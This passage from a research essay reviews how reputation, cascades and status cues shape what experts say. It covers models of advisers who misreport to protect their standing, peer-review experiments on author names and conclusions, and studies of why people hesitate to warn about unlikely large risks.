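Cascades are fragile because so little evidence supports them. One new public result as good as a single expert's private signal can make people use their own evidence again, even after thousands have copied one another. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that if signals are right 75 per cent of the time, the 1,000th person is in a correct cascade with probability 0.81. With an average of ten public results along the way, this rises to 0.98. Conformity that people maintain by punishing dissenters isn't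 fragile in this way, and becomes more robust as more people conform. This difference gives outsiders a rough test. If good new results appear and experts still won't discuss a claim, a cascade is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The test can't show why experts have long rejected cold fusion, because critics deny that there have been any good new results.

The 1992 paper offers suggestive cases as evidence. Doctors removed the tonsils of millions of children more or less routinely, without support from controlled studies. In 1938, some English regions had half the national rate and others three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Doctors copying one another would produce this pattern, but so would medical schools that taught different things. Economists have since produced cascades in laboratories by having people draw coloured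 balls and announce their guesses in turn, although subjects tend to trust their own draw more than they should under the model. None of this shows how often scientists' opinions form this way. If they do, collecting opinions separately helps. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that a patient seeking a second opinion should perhaps not tell the second doctor what the first one said.

### Avoiding what disreputable people say

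In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) describes an adviser who may say something she believes is false even though she wants exactly what her listener wants. His main example is a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to address racism. Because racists also oppose affirmative action, a policy maker who hears her real opinion will think it more likely that she is racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she considers mistaken so that he will listen to her in future.

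In Morris's model, the right answer to a question is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The adviser has evidence that is better than chance but not conclusive, and her listener cannot verify it. She may be honest and share his aims, or biased and always want him to act as if the answer were 1. She gives her advice, he acts on it, and both learn the answer. He then revises his opinion of her and asks her advice on a new question.

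Suppose that half of advisers are honest, that their evidence is right three times in four, and that biased advisers always say 1. Take 800 advisers and let the honest ones report what they see:

| True answer | Honest advisers who say 1 | Biased advisers who say 1 | Honest share of those who say 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 300 | 400 | 43 per cent |
| 0 | 100 | 400 | 20 per cent |

If an adviser says 1 and turns out to be right, her reputation for honesty falls from 50 to 43 per cent. If she says 0, it rises to 100 per cent even when she is wrong, because a biased adviser would never say 0. Morris proves that whenever the advice carries any information, one of the two answers damages the adviser's reputation, whether or not it is true.

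An honest adviser whose evidence points to 1 must therefore choose between giving good advice now and having influence later. With the numbers above, Morris's formulas imply that she can be relied on to tell the truth as long as her future advice matters to her no more than about twelve times as much as the present decision. If the future matters enough to her, she says 0 so often that hearing it gives the listener no information, and he learns nothing from any adviser. Morris points out that this complete loss of information is certain only when the present question is relatively unimportant. That limits the harm from any one lie, but an expert with a long career ahead may face many questions that each seem minor compared with all those still to come.

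Suppose now that 1 means "this disreputable subject deserves funding", and that enthusiasts say so whatever the evidence. A careful physicist who finds good evidence for the subject loses standing by reporting it, even if later work proves her right. As careful people stop saying it, enthusiasts make up a larger share of those who still do, so the next careful person loses more standing. This is close to Price's reputation trap, except that Morris's listeners don't want to punish anyone and are only drawing reasonable conclusions about whom to trust. Similarly, an honest peer reviewer can have a reason to be harsher than she thinks a paper deserves if the editor suspects she may be ideologically biased in its favour.

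The result depends on everyone knowing which way biased advisers lean. If there are only two possible answers and an adviser is equally likely to be biased in either direction, neither answer makes her look more biased, so she can safely tell the truth. With a range of possible answers, Morris expects advisers' answers to cluster in the middle, so an expert on a subject that attracts both zealous believers and zealous debunkers might give a moderate answer whatever she thought.

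The listener's suspicion can also lead biased advisers to tell the truth more often, and it helps the listener find out whom to distrust. These benefits may or may not outweigh the loss of honest advice.

### Withheld findings and simplified advice

Morris notes that concern for reputation could make advisers tell the truth if they could prove what evidence they had seen. Scientists can publish their data, which should help keep them honest, but a researcher who can't fake a finding can still withhold it. *Self-Censorship of Hard Information* (Orzach, 2025) shows that a researcher might do this because colleagues may wonder what sort of person would have looked into the question.

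Suppose half of researchers are biased, and 60 per cent of the biased ones have data on a sensitive question, compared with 20 per cent of the unbiased ones. If everyone with data published, a researcher who published would have a 25 per cent chance of being unbiased, while one who published nothing would have a 67 per cent chance. If researchers care enough about their reputations, they may all withhold their data, even when both groups would want policy makers to act on it. The incentive reverses if unbiased researchers are more likely to have the data, because publishing then makes a researcher seem less likely to be biased.

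Orzach proposes that researchers commit, before they see their results, to publishing them. He reports that a third of economists who run randomised trials already file plans stating which outcomes they will publish, though mainly to prevent selective analysis. A plan works as a commitment only if someone else, such as a journal or a sponsor, can enforce it.

Orzach also cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of psychology professors said that researchers could not mention some empirically supported conclusions without being punished. Ninety-one per cent said they were at least somewhat likely to censor themselves in publications. These answers fit his model but do not test it, because professors could fear punishment for reasons unrelated to what a finding suggests about the person who reports it.

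An expert can also give advice but leave out whatever would show how much he knows. In *Why do experts give simple advice?*, Davies (2022) considers an expert who can tell someone either to take an action or to take it only under a certain condition. The condition is useful only if the expert is competent, and he doesn't know whether he is. Suppose half of experts are competent, a competent expert's conditional advice is right 90 per cent of the time, and all other advice is right half the time. Conditional advice is then right 70 per cent of the time on average. If it proves right, the expert's reputation for competence rises from 50 to 64 per cent, and if it proves wrong, it drops to 17 per cent. Simple advice doesn't change his reputation, because its accuracy does not depend on his skill.

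If he would lose his post when his reputation fell below 50 per cent, conditional advice gives him a 30 per cent chance of losing it and simple advice gives him none. He will give the simple advice, even though it is worse, if he values the post enough. By analogy, scientists who fear for their positions will prefer general statements to specific ones that could reveal a mistake. However, experts may also simplify because people find detailed advice hard to follow, and an outsider who hears only the simple version can't easily tell which reason applies.

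### When it pays to be bold

Reputation can reward boldness as well as caution. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) argue that a forecaster who wants to seem well informed will shift his forecasts towards what everybody expected beforehand if his audience takes them as honest. An audience that knows about this incentive can allow for it, but the forecasts will still be imprecise. They argue that forecasters competing in a contest that only the most accurate can win will instead spread their forecasts out more than their information justifies. The handbook chapter *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* explains that the public pays far more attention to the best forecaster than to the second best, and that a sole winner gets more glory than one who shares the prize. Exaggerating therefore reduces a forecaster's chance of winning but makes him more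 visible if he wins.

Suppose that, in the earlier flood example, 100 forecasters all know the risk of a flood next year is 5 per cent, and each announces whether there will be one. Those who turn out right share one unit of attention equally, and those who turn out wrong lose nothing. If 99 of them predict no flood, the last can expect 0.95/100 = 0.0095 units by agreeing and 0.05 units by predicting a flood. He can therefore expect about five times as much attention from a forecast that he considers 95 per cent likely to be wrong. Under these rules, a lone prediction of a flood brings more expected attention than agreeing whenever there are at least 20 forecasters.

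Other forecasters will notice the opportunity, and once five of the 100 predict a flood, both forecasts have the same expected reward. An outsider who polled all 100 could then read the correct risk from the proportion predicting a flood, but she would be badly misled if she heard from only one of those five.

A failed prediction usually does real experts some harm. An expert who depends on colleagues for jobs and grants probably has incentives closer to the warner's, while one who sells books or has no academic standing to lose is probably closer to the contestant. Even in a setting like Morris's, concern for reputation can sometimes have the opposite effect. Chen and Ishida (2014), in *Careerist Experts and Political Incorrectness*, find circumstances in which it leads unbiased experts to deliberately take the politically incorrect side.

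Economists can test these ideas on professional forecasters, whose published numbers can be compared with the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen plot the individual growth forecasts that Business Week printed for 1972 to 2004 against actual growth. Forecasts can vary widely even when nobody is trying to stand out, because honest people with different information disagree. Stronger evidence would be forecasters giving too much weight to information only they have. Some evidence suggests that professional forecasters do this, and that they underreact to public information such as central bank announcements. Forecasters competing for attention would behave this way, but so would forecasters who are overconfident about their own information.

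Bold forecasters may also make other experts more cautious. If some people make confident predictions about a subject to get attention, listeners may come to associate such predictions with attention-seekers. By Morris's reasoning, a careful expert who independently reaches a similar conclusion would then risk more damage to their reputation by saying so.

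## Experiments: how names, conclusions and distance from the field affect reviewers

Peer review, in which editors and funders ask researchers to assess work before deciding whether to publish or fund it, is a good place to test how experts respond to social cues. Experimenters can reveal *status bias*, judging the same work differently according to its author's standing, by changing only the name on a manuscript. They have also changed a study's conclusion but not its methods, and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals near to or far from their own speciality.

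### One finance paper with three title pages

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment using a finance paper by two authors of very different standing. Vernon Smith won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002 and had about 54,000 citations on Google Scholar. Sabiou Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42 citations. Both worked at Chapman University, so their institution could not explain a difference in reviewers' verdicts.

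The editor of the Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance invited about 3,300 researchers to review the paper. The manuscript they received named Smith, Inoua or nobody as its corresponding author, and never named both. Nobody had posted or presented the paper anywhere, so reviewers could not look up who wrote it. In the main comparison the invitations were anonymous too, and reviewers saw a name only after agreeing to review. They wrote 313 reports:

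| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Smith | 23 per cent | 19 per cent | 38 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Nobody | 48 per cent | 28 per cent | 22 per cent | 2 per cent |
| Inoua | 65 per cent | 25 per cent | 8 per cent | 2 per cent |

These differences could easily decide whether a paper was published, because the journal had recently published 93 per cent of the papers it sent back for revision. Reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks on all six of the publisher's standard questions, including whether the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Widely cited reviewers responded to the names in much the same way as other reviewers.

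Huber and colleagues doubt that reviewers were helping a friend or seeking a favour, since few can have known Smith personally and the authors never learned who had reviewed the paper. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a good impression of one thing raises people's ratings of everything connected with it.

Reviewers could defend giving weight to Smith's name, since his record is certainly evidence about the paper for someone who hasn't read it and may still help with things a reader can't check, such as whether the authors handled their data carefully. It is harder to see how his record could improve a table. The editor also sees the name, so if she and the reviewer both give credit for it, it counts twice. But the experiment can't show what verdict the paper deserved, so the verdict on the anonymous version was not necessarily right.

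In two further versions, the invitation itself named an author. Among the researchers who replied, 38.5 per cent accepted when it named Smith, 30.7 per cent when it named nobody and 28.5 per cent when it named Inoua. Chance could explain the small gap between the last two figures. Smith's fame therefore made researchers more willing to accept, while Inoua's obscurity did the paper little or no harm until people started reading it.

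The reviewers who knew Inoua's name when they agreed to read the paper were also more lenient than those who learned it later, and their verdicts did not differ significantly from those of reviewers who read the anonymous version. If the same happens with outside claims, the few experts who choose to examine a claim from an unknown person are probably more sympathetic to it than their colleagues would be. Anyone relying on their verdicts should allow for that.

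These results come from a single paper in one field, with an unusually famous author. Reviewers knew their reports would be part of a study, but not what it was about.

Forty years earlier, Peters and Ceci had tried something similar without a comparison group. As Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin recount in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (2017), the two psychologists took twelve prestigious papers, with the authors' permission, and resubmitted them to the journals that had published them. They invented new authors and obscure institutions, such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Editors or reviewers recognised three of the papers. The journals rejected eight of the nine that went through full review, often citing serious flaws in the methods.

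Peters and Ceci did not resubmit any papers under the original names, so nobody knows how many of those the journals would have rejected. If a journal rejected four in five submissions at random, it would have a 44 per cent chance of rejecting at least eight out of nine, whoever wrote them. Random choice is an extreme assumption, though Rothwell and Martyn later found that reviewers in their study agreed no more often than chance would predict. The experiment is therefore better evidence that peer review is unreliable than that reviewers defer to famous names. Critics also questioned the ethics of deceiving editors and reviewers.

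### Hiding names at a conference and a publisher

Tomkins and colleagues ran an experiment at WSDM, a computer science conference on web search and data mining. They randomly split the reviewers into two equal groups. One group worked *single-blind*, where reviewers see authors' names but authors don't see theirs. The other worked *double-blind*, with names hidden on both sides. The organisers aimed to give each of 500 papers two reviewers from each group.

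Seeing the names multiplied the odds of a favourable recommendation by an estimated 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for those from a top university and 2.10 for those from a top company. A paper that would otherwise have a 30 per cent chance of a favourable recommendation would have a chance of about 41, 40 or 47 per cent, respectively. Reviewers who saw the names gave nearly the same scores on average as those who didn't, so seeing the names seems to have moved approval from some authors to others.

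Reviewers at WSDM first bid for the papers they would like to read. Those who could see authors' names bid for fewer, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9, and slightly favoured papers from top universities and companies. This shows that names affected which papers reviewers wanted to read as well as how they judged them, but it also makes the main result harder to interpret. Single-blind reviewers may have chosen some papers because they already liked the author's work, while double-blind reviewers chose by topic.

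*On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (2019) criticises the statistical method too. Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from its double-blind scores, then tested whether fame still predicted the single-blind recommendations after accounting for that estimate. But the scores of two double-blind reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, so the estimate was rough. If famous authors do write better papers, a rough estimate will miss some of the difference, and the missing part may then appear in the results as an effect of fame. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* proposes comparing the two sets of reviews directly.

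Data from a large physics publisher avoid some of these problems. *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023) examined 156,015 submissions to the 57 journals of IOP Publishing. Between November 2020 and December 2021, 49 of them began encouraging authors to remove their names from manuscripts. The journals changed at different times, so Smirnova and colleagues could compare journals that had changed with journals that had not, and allow for trends that affected them all. This is a quasi-experiment, because the publisher did not choose the dates at random.

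Only 22 per cent of manuscripts submitted under the new policy were anonymous. Even so, the policy made lead authors with no citations 2.4 percentage points more likely to get a positive review and 5.6 points more likely to have their manuscript accepted. For those with 1 to 100 citations, the likelihood of a positive review fell by 1.8 points and that of acceptance by 4.6. Those with more than 100 also did slightly worse, but the differences could be due to chance.

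Editors could always see the names, so the policy should not have affected which papers they rejected before review, and Smirnova and colleagues found no significant change in those rejections. They estimate that uncited authors who removed their names increased their chance of acceptance by about 19 percentage points. To get this figure, they assume that the policy affected acceptance only through the manuscripts that became anonymous. They found citation records for only 54 per cent of lead authors.

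The policy had much smaller effects than Smith's name did. Most IOP authors left their names on their papers, and probably few were as well known to their reviewers as a Nobel laureate. Other experiments suggest that the size of status bias depends on the setting. In an experiment with 1,498 papers at the American Economic Review, summarised by Tomkins and colleagues, Rebecca Blank found no significant effect for authors at the top or bottom institutions, but those in the middle did better when reviewers could see who they were. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* reports little effect from authors' countries and institutions across a wider range of disciplines. Reviewers may be influenced less by an institution than by a famous person.

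Acceptance rates alone are weak evidence of bias. Science and Science Advances accepted 11.6 per cent of papers from the most prestigious institutions and 3.4 per cent from the least prestigious, according to the University of Vermont's description of an analysis of more than 110,000 submissions. The researchers could not assess the manuscripts themselves, and they warned against attributing the gap to prestige, since some of it may reflect better papers.

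### Do names make reviews more accurate?

In one study, reviewers who saw authors' names predicted the success of the work about as well as those who didn't, which makes status bias harder to defend. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) compared single-blind and double-blind reviews of 530 submissions to an academic conference. Both kinds of rating were about equally good at predicting eventual publication and how highly judges rated a subset of the work as posters, but neither predicted how good the accepted talks were. The two systems shared only 40 per cent of their top-rated submissions, partly because individual ratings were so noisy.

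Seeing the names therefore gave reviewers no detectable advantage, even though single-blind reviewers did use them, for instance by favouring submissions with more senior co-authors. Names may still carry useful information that reviewers use badly or can already get from the text.

*Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (2021) uses 5,027 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that stopped showing reviewers the authors' names in 2018. Scores for the most prestigious authors fell after the change. Papers rejected under the old system later received more citations than those rejected under the new one, which suggests that reviewers were better at identifying weak papers when they couldn't see the names. Prestige alone is unlikely to explain this result, because if well-known authors attract citations whatever they write, rejecting more of their papers should have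 made the rejected papers more cited. But the study compares different years, and machine learning was changing quickly.

Reviewers may know who wrote a manuscript even when the name has been removed, because researchers often post preprints, which are versions of their papers put online before review. *The Double Bind* (Pranav, Storks and Lauscher, 2026) found that in language technology, elite institutions posted preprints at a rate of 52 per cent by 2025, compared with 36 per cent for others. If many reviewers know who the authors are, experiments that compare open with supposedly anonymous review will underestimate status bias.

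### Experiments that changed the conclusion

Researchers can test how experts treat an unwelcome result by changing a study's findings while keeping its methods the same. In 1970 the psychologists Goodstein and Brazis sent other psychologists one of two abstracts describing a study of astrology, identical except that one reported evidence for astrology and the other reported none. Psychologists who received the negative version thought the study was better designed and more valid.

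In *Biased Evaluation of Abstracts Depending on Topic and Conclusion* (2010), Hergovich, Schott and Burger varied both the topic and the conclusion of research abstracts. They again concluded that psychologists judged research partly by whether its conclusion fitted their beliefs. An abstract gives a reader little to assess, so the conclusion may matter more in these experiments than it would with a full paper.

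Resch, Ernst and Garrow (2000) ran a related test in medicine, *A randomized controlled study of reviewer bias against an unconventional therapy*. They wrote two versions of a short report on treating obesity, made to look like a real submission, which differed only in whether the treatment was orthodox or unconventional. They randomly assigned 398 reviewers to one version or the other and received 141 usable assessments. Reviewers rated the orthodox version significantly higher. But opinions of both versions varied widely, and Resch and colleagues thought the bias was probably too small to keep good papers on unconventional treatments out of orthodox journals.

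Reviewers in this study did not know they were being studied. In an earlier trial of reviewer bias, Ernst, Resch and Uher (1992) told participants only afterwards, and argued that such research would be impossible with informed consent. Huber and colleagues obtained consent by telling reviewers they were in a study, but concealed what it was testing. That is easier to justify, but reviewers who know they are being studied may take more care to be fair.

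In *Biased Reviewers?*, a letter to The Scientist about the obesity study, Green asked what the unconventional treatment was and whether there had been any rational reason for using it. This objection is serious because a reviewer who marks down a treatment just for being unfamiliar is biased, but one who does so because it would have to work in a way that contradicts well-established chemistry may be right, even though the reported trial is the same in both cases.

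### When a surprising result should lower trust in a study

Bayes' rule shows why a conclusion can be evidence about the quality of the study behind it. Suppose that half of all studies have a hidden flaw and come out positive half the time, whatever the truth. The other half are sound and give the right answer 95 per cent of the time. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that astrology works. Before she sees the result, the study is 50 per cent likely to be flawed. If it finds evidence for astrology, the probability of a flaw rises to

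0.5 × 0.5 / [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.05)] = 0.91

If it finds none, the same calculation gives 35 per cent. She should trust the positive study much less, even though both studies describe their methods in the same words. If she had thought astrology had an even chance of working, neither result would have changed her opinion of the study's quality.

But this reasoning applies only to flaws she can't see, so it gives her no reason to call a sample too small in one version and large enough in the other. It doesn't justify ignoring the result either, because on these figures a positive study should raise her probability that astrology works from 0.1 per cent to about 0.26 per cent. If she decides that the study is bad because of its result, then dismisses the result because the study is bad, no study of this kind could change her mind.

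In *The influence of prior beliefs on scientific judgments of evidence quality* (1993), Koehler gave research reports to science graduate students and to scientists on opposite sides of the dispute about extrasensory perception. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their beliefs. The difference was larger for general judgements, such as the overall quality of the methods, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This is roughly what one would expect from readers who suspected hidden flaws. Koehler concluded that the pattern might be defensible by Bayesian standards, but he also gave arguments against scientists judging evidence this way.

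One such argument is that readers of a journal already discount surprising results. If reviewers also reject surprising papers because they doubt them, readers will unknowingly discount a second time, and the published evidence will look more one-sided than the research was.

An experiment that changes a study's conclusion and asks only for general ratings of quality can't show whether reviewers are biased or are sensibly using their prior beliefs. Specific questions like Koehler's come closer if they ask about features that are visible and identical in both versions, because prior beliefs can't justify rating those features differently. Researchers could also have some reviewers judge the methods before seeing any result. Comparing the ratings would show whether reviewers who see the results are too harsh on studies they dislike or too kind to those they like, which would need different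 remedies.

A stricter test would record what each reader believes before and after reading. Someone using Bayes' rule may move only slightly towards a result she finds implausible, but she should not move away from it if she thinks a positive result is even slightly more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. Becoming more doubtful after reading a positive study would be hard to defend, unless something in the study made the reader suspect fraud, for example.

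### Distance from a proposal, and novelty

Experts may judge outside claims more harshly or more kindly as the subject gets further from their own. The best evidence on this comes from *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), by Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, who helped an American medical school run a competition for research grants on endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers, some from that speciality and some from outside it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, giving 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. Evaluators did not know who had written the proposals or who else was judging them.

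Evaluators gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. Variation in this distance accounted for 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, which is substantial given that the standard deviation of scores was 1.7 points after allowing for differences between proposals and between evaluators. Specialists may have noticed more faults, because a problem with feasibility may be obvious only to someone who has tried the method, while a proposal's promise is usually easy to see. Boudreau and colleagues found that their data did not fit two other explanations: that distant evaluators were merely less precise, or that evaluators were serving their own interests.

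On this evidence, an expert judging work outside her speciality is likely to be too generous, because she cannot see its flaws. That may help explain why people just outside a field can become enthusiastic about an idea its specialists have given up on. But these proposals had no bad reputation and their authors' names were hidden, so evaluators had no social cue that might have warned them off.

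Very novel proposals also received lower scores, by a similar margin, though moderate novelty helped. This result is less secure because Boudreau and colleagues could randomly assign evaluators but not novelty. They suspect that evaluators misunderstood ideas from outside the established way of thinking, but they could not rule out that such ideas really are worse on average, which would also explain the low scores.

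Journal reviewers may be more open to novelty than this suggests. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and reviewers' recommendations. But researchers probably don't submit their strangest ideas to journals as finished papers, and may be more willing to propose them in a competition that asks for new hypotheses.

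### Whether reviewers revise their scores

Experts seldom judge alone. In a 2019 working paper, *Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?*, Teplitskiy, who also worked on the IOP study, and other colleagues tested how experts respond to one another's scores. They asked 277 faculty members at American medical schools to score early-stage research proposals, then showed each reviewer invented scores, presented as those of anonymous colleagues, and let them revise their own. Very highly cited reviewers changed their scores 24 per cent less often than others, and women changed theirs 13 per cent more often than men. Reviewers seldom raised a very low score.

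These reviewers had formed opinions before they saw anyone else's, unlike most people in an information cascade. They also had little reason to protect their reputations, because the exchange was anonymous. But reviewers who gave very low scores were reluctant to change them, which could still make a panel conservative. At IOP, Smirnova and colleagues found that final decisions seemed to follow the most negative recommendation more than the average one. A proposal that most reviewers like and one strongly dislikes may then do worse than one that everybody finds acceptable.

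Nearly all the reviewers in these experiments judged work in or near their own field. Even the most distant evaluators in Boudreau's study were medical school researchers reading formal proposals about disease, so they could follow at least some of what they read. An economist who hears that cold fusion works understands much less, so she might rely on names more than any of these reviewers did. The experiments do not test this, and they leave out the risk to her reputation if colleagues see her take the claim seriously. Researchers could test both by giving academics a short account of a claim from an unrelated field, randomly varying who makes it, and recording who asks to read more when the request is private and when colleagues can see it.

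## Experiments and publication data: what a failed warning or a wrong result costs

The reviewers in these experiments risked little because authors did not know who had judged their work. An expert who publicly warns of a danger or publishes a result that turns out to be wrong has more to lose. Psychologists have measured how much people fear blame for a failed warning, and economists have used citations to estimate how much some published errors harmed the scientists responsible.

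### Warning in public and in private

In *Crying wolf*, Caviola, Coleman and colleagues (2024) report ten studies with 5,342 participants on why people hesitate to warn about unlikely but very large dangers. They suspected that people expect others to call them alarmist and blame them for wasted money if nothing happens. The flood example illustrated this problem with invented numbers.

In the first study, 397 Americans imagined that they were experts on biological risks who saw a 5 per cent chance of an extremely dangerous new virus within three years. The virus would kill millions, but a $10 billion vaccine programme would prevent all the harm. Half the participants were told that any warning would carry their name, and half that it would be anonymous. The researchers assured both groups that decision-makers would take the warning seriously. On a seven-point scale, willingness to warn averaged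 5.25 in the anonymous group and 4.56 in the named group, which was still above the middle of the scale. Concern about blame averaged 2.90 in the anonymous group and 4.12 in the named group. Both groups faced the same virus and the same costs, so the difference probably comes from being named.

People may also neglect unlikely dangers for reasons unrelated to reputation. Marginal Revolution's *Is there a neglect of low-probability gains?* (2022) describes research by Prinsloo, Barasz and Norton. Participants turned down small chances of a large reward, such as a 1 per cent chance of $99, more often than likelier rewards with the same expected value, and some paid to avoid the unlikely ones. A similar habit might make people slow to warn about a 1 per cent risk, but it can't explain why they prefer to warn anonymously.

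Caviola and colleagues tested that preference with 539 Americans who imagined knowing about a coming storm. Some were told it had a 1 per cent chance of killing 100 million people, and others that it had a 99 per cent chance of killing one million, so expected deaths were almost equal. They would warn publicly unless they gave up a quarter of a month's income to do it anonymously. Average willingness to pay was 3.67 for the unlikely storm and 3.24 for the likely one, and fear of blame was also higher for the unlikely storm. But the unlikely storm would also kill a hundred times as many people, so participants may have expected more ridicule for such an extreme warning, whatever its probability. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the probability while holding the death toll fixed.

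In a Mandarin version, 381 Chinese participants were more willing than the Americans to pay for anonymity, whether the storm was likely or unlikely. The researchers suggest that people in a more collectivist country may care more about what others think. Fear of the authorities might also explain the result.

In the third study, 498 elected local policymakers in the United States imagined that they alone knew of a threat to their municipality's revenue, either a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million or a 99 per cent chance of losing $1 million. They would warn the public in a newspaper article and could choose whether to sign it. The policymakers favoured anonymity more when the loss was unlikely. On a five-point scale, their answers averaged 3.87 for the unlikely loss and 4.14 for the likely one, so higher numbers must mean a stronger preference for signing. Both averages were nearer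 the signing end and differed by only about a quarter of a point. Politicians may like to be seen raising an alarm, which academics have less reason to want.

In the fourth study, Caviola and colleagues asked 500 AI researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences to imagine spending the next five years warning society and the government about two risks from advanced AI. The risks were equally important to prepare for, but one was unlikely and severe while the other was likely and moderate. Worry about criticism averaged 3.56 for the severe risk and 2.96 for the moderate one. These ratings measure worry and don't show how many researchers would have kept quiet. The comparison also has the same weakness as the storm study, since a severe risk from AI may sound more like science fiction than a moderate one.

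All these choices were hypothetical, so nobody signed a real warning or had a grant or promotion at stake. Evidence from outside the laboratory is thinner. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites an argument that climate scientists may understate their estimates of risk to avoid seeming alarmist, and another that such pressures can affect which problems scientists study. Both arguments are plausible, but it is hard to prove that a published estimate is lower than the one its author privately believed.

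### Who warns first

Participants in the fifth study were much more likely to warn about an unlikely, large-scale risk if others had already done so. This fits Scharfstein and Stein's model, in which being wrong along with others damages a reputation less than being wrong alone. In the sixth study, a simulation, experts who differed in their estimates of a danger's likelihood also differed in how soon they would speak, and the most worried could set off a series of warnings from the rest.

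Whether a group of experts gives a warning can depend on one person. Suppose ten experts are all concerned about something. The first would warn alone, the second would warn once one person had, the third once two had, and so on, so all ten end up warning. If the first is on leave that month, nobody warns, although the other nine are just as concerned. An outsider would count either ten warnings or none, and neither number would be a good guide to the experts' opinions.

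Early warnings of this kind, unlike the early choices in an information cascade, can bring out information as long as each expert who joins in already believed what he signs.

People in the seventh study were also more willing to warn when there was objective evidence of the danger. Someone who points out an asteroid that anyone can see takes little risk, because nobody can question his judgement if it misses. But if his estimate comes from a chain of difficult arguments, his listeners have to trust him, and he can expect more blame if nothing happens. People who hear outside claims usually have to take them on trust in this way, even when specialists can check them.

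Caviola and colleagues propose systems in which experts publish their estimates, arguments and evidence anonymously, along with a general description of their expertise. That should work well when others can check the evidence. But when a warning rests on personal judgement, listeners wouldn't have the warner's track record, which Goldman thought might be their best evidence of whom to trust. Anonymous experts could also exaggerate without risking their reputations. Another proposal is for institutions to ask experts regularly to list every risk they see, including unlikely ones. An expert could then report a 1 per cent risk under her own name, because she would only be answering a question.

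### How people judge a warning that came to nothing

People who issue warnings have reason to expect blame because of *outcome bias*, the habit of judging a decision by how things turned out rather than by what was known at the time. Suppose a gambler wins $10 if a die shows a four and pays $1 otherwise. He gains about 83 cents on average, so he should take the bet, even though he will lose five times in six. An observer who calls him foolish because he lost shows outcome bias.

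In their eighth study, Caviola and colleagues found that people considered a warning less justifiable if the danger did not occur than if it did. Judges and lawyers made the same mistake, although they often have to assess in their work what a person could reasonably have known.

The same bias can count against people who keep quiet. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń ran ten experiments with 2,043 participants, comparing actions that led to harm with actions that led to none. When harm followed, participants thought it had been more likely, and so judged the person more negligent. After a flood, people would presumably think a 5 per cent risk had been higher, and blame an engineer who had known of it and said nothing. But they would first have to find out that he knew, whereas everybody remembers a public warning.

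Some loss of trust after a failed warning is reasonable, and Bayes' rule shows how much. Suppose that half of all warners are careful, so that the dangers they describe occur as often as they say. The other half are alarmists, whose dangers occur one time in 1,000 whatever they say. Listeners can't tell them apart and start at 50 per cent. After one warning, they should put the probability that the warner is careful at:

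| | Danger occurs | Danger does not occur |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warner said 5 per cent | 98 per cent | 49 per cent |
| Warner said 90 per cent | 99.9 per cent | 9 per cent |

A warner who gave a 5 per cent chance of danger should lose almost no reputation if the danger fails to appear, and gain a great deal if it does. On average, these two effects leave a careful warner's reputation at about 51 per cent, slightly better than before she spoke, so she would have no reason to keep quiet if listeners judged her this way. The flood example produced a disincentive because it assumed that people give too little credit for a correct warning compared with the blame for a failed one. Outcome bias is one reason they might do so.

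Many warnings come without a number, and listeners who hear only "there will be a pandemic" may treat the warner as if she had said 90 per cent. In their ninth study, Caviola and colleagues found that when a danger failed to appear, people considered the warner more trustworthy and less blameworthy if she had stated how likely she thought it was. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports some supporting evidence from LeClerc and Joslyn, who found people more likely to trust and follow snow and ice warnings that included a probability. Weather forecasters have an advantage because the public sees the outcome of their forecasts every day, whereas someone who gives a 5 per cent probability for an event that nobody has seen before can't show that such estimates of hers are usually right.

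A stated probability can also become an excuse. The blog essay *how much should the ideal person cry wolf* argues that if a wolf attack would be a hundred times worse than a false alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth raising to stop one attack. It accepts that this would give an alarmist "plausible deniability" for any number of failed warnings, and recommends scoring people's predictions over time. In the example above, 20 separate warnings of 5 per cent that all came to nothing would lower the probability that the warner is careful from 50 per cent to 27 per cent. That is a real loss, but few experts issue 20 warnings about different dangers.

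It is less certain than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests that false alarms make the public ignore later warnings. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a study of flood prediction, describes the effect as still debatable, because a survey linked people's trust in a weather agency to how accurate they thought its warnings were, but many other researchers have called the effect a myth. False alarms also burden listeners. Villagers who leave their beds for every alarm may reasonably start ignoring a boy even if each warning is justified from his point of view, because their lost sleep doesn't affect him.

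### What a retraction costs the authors

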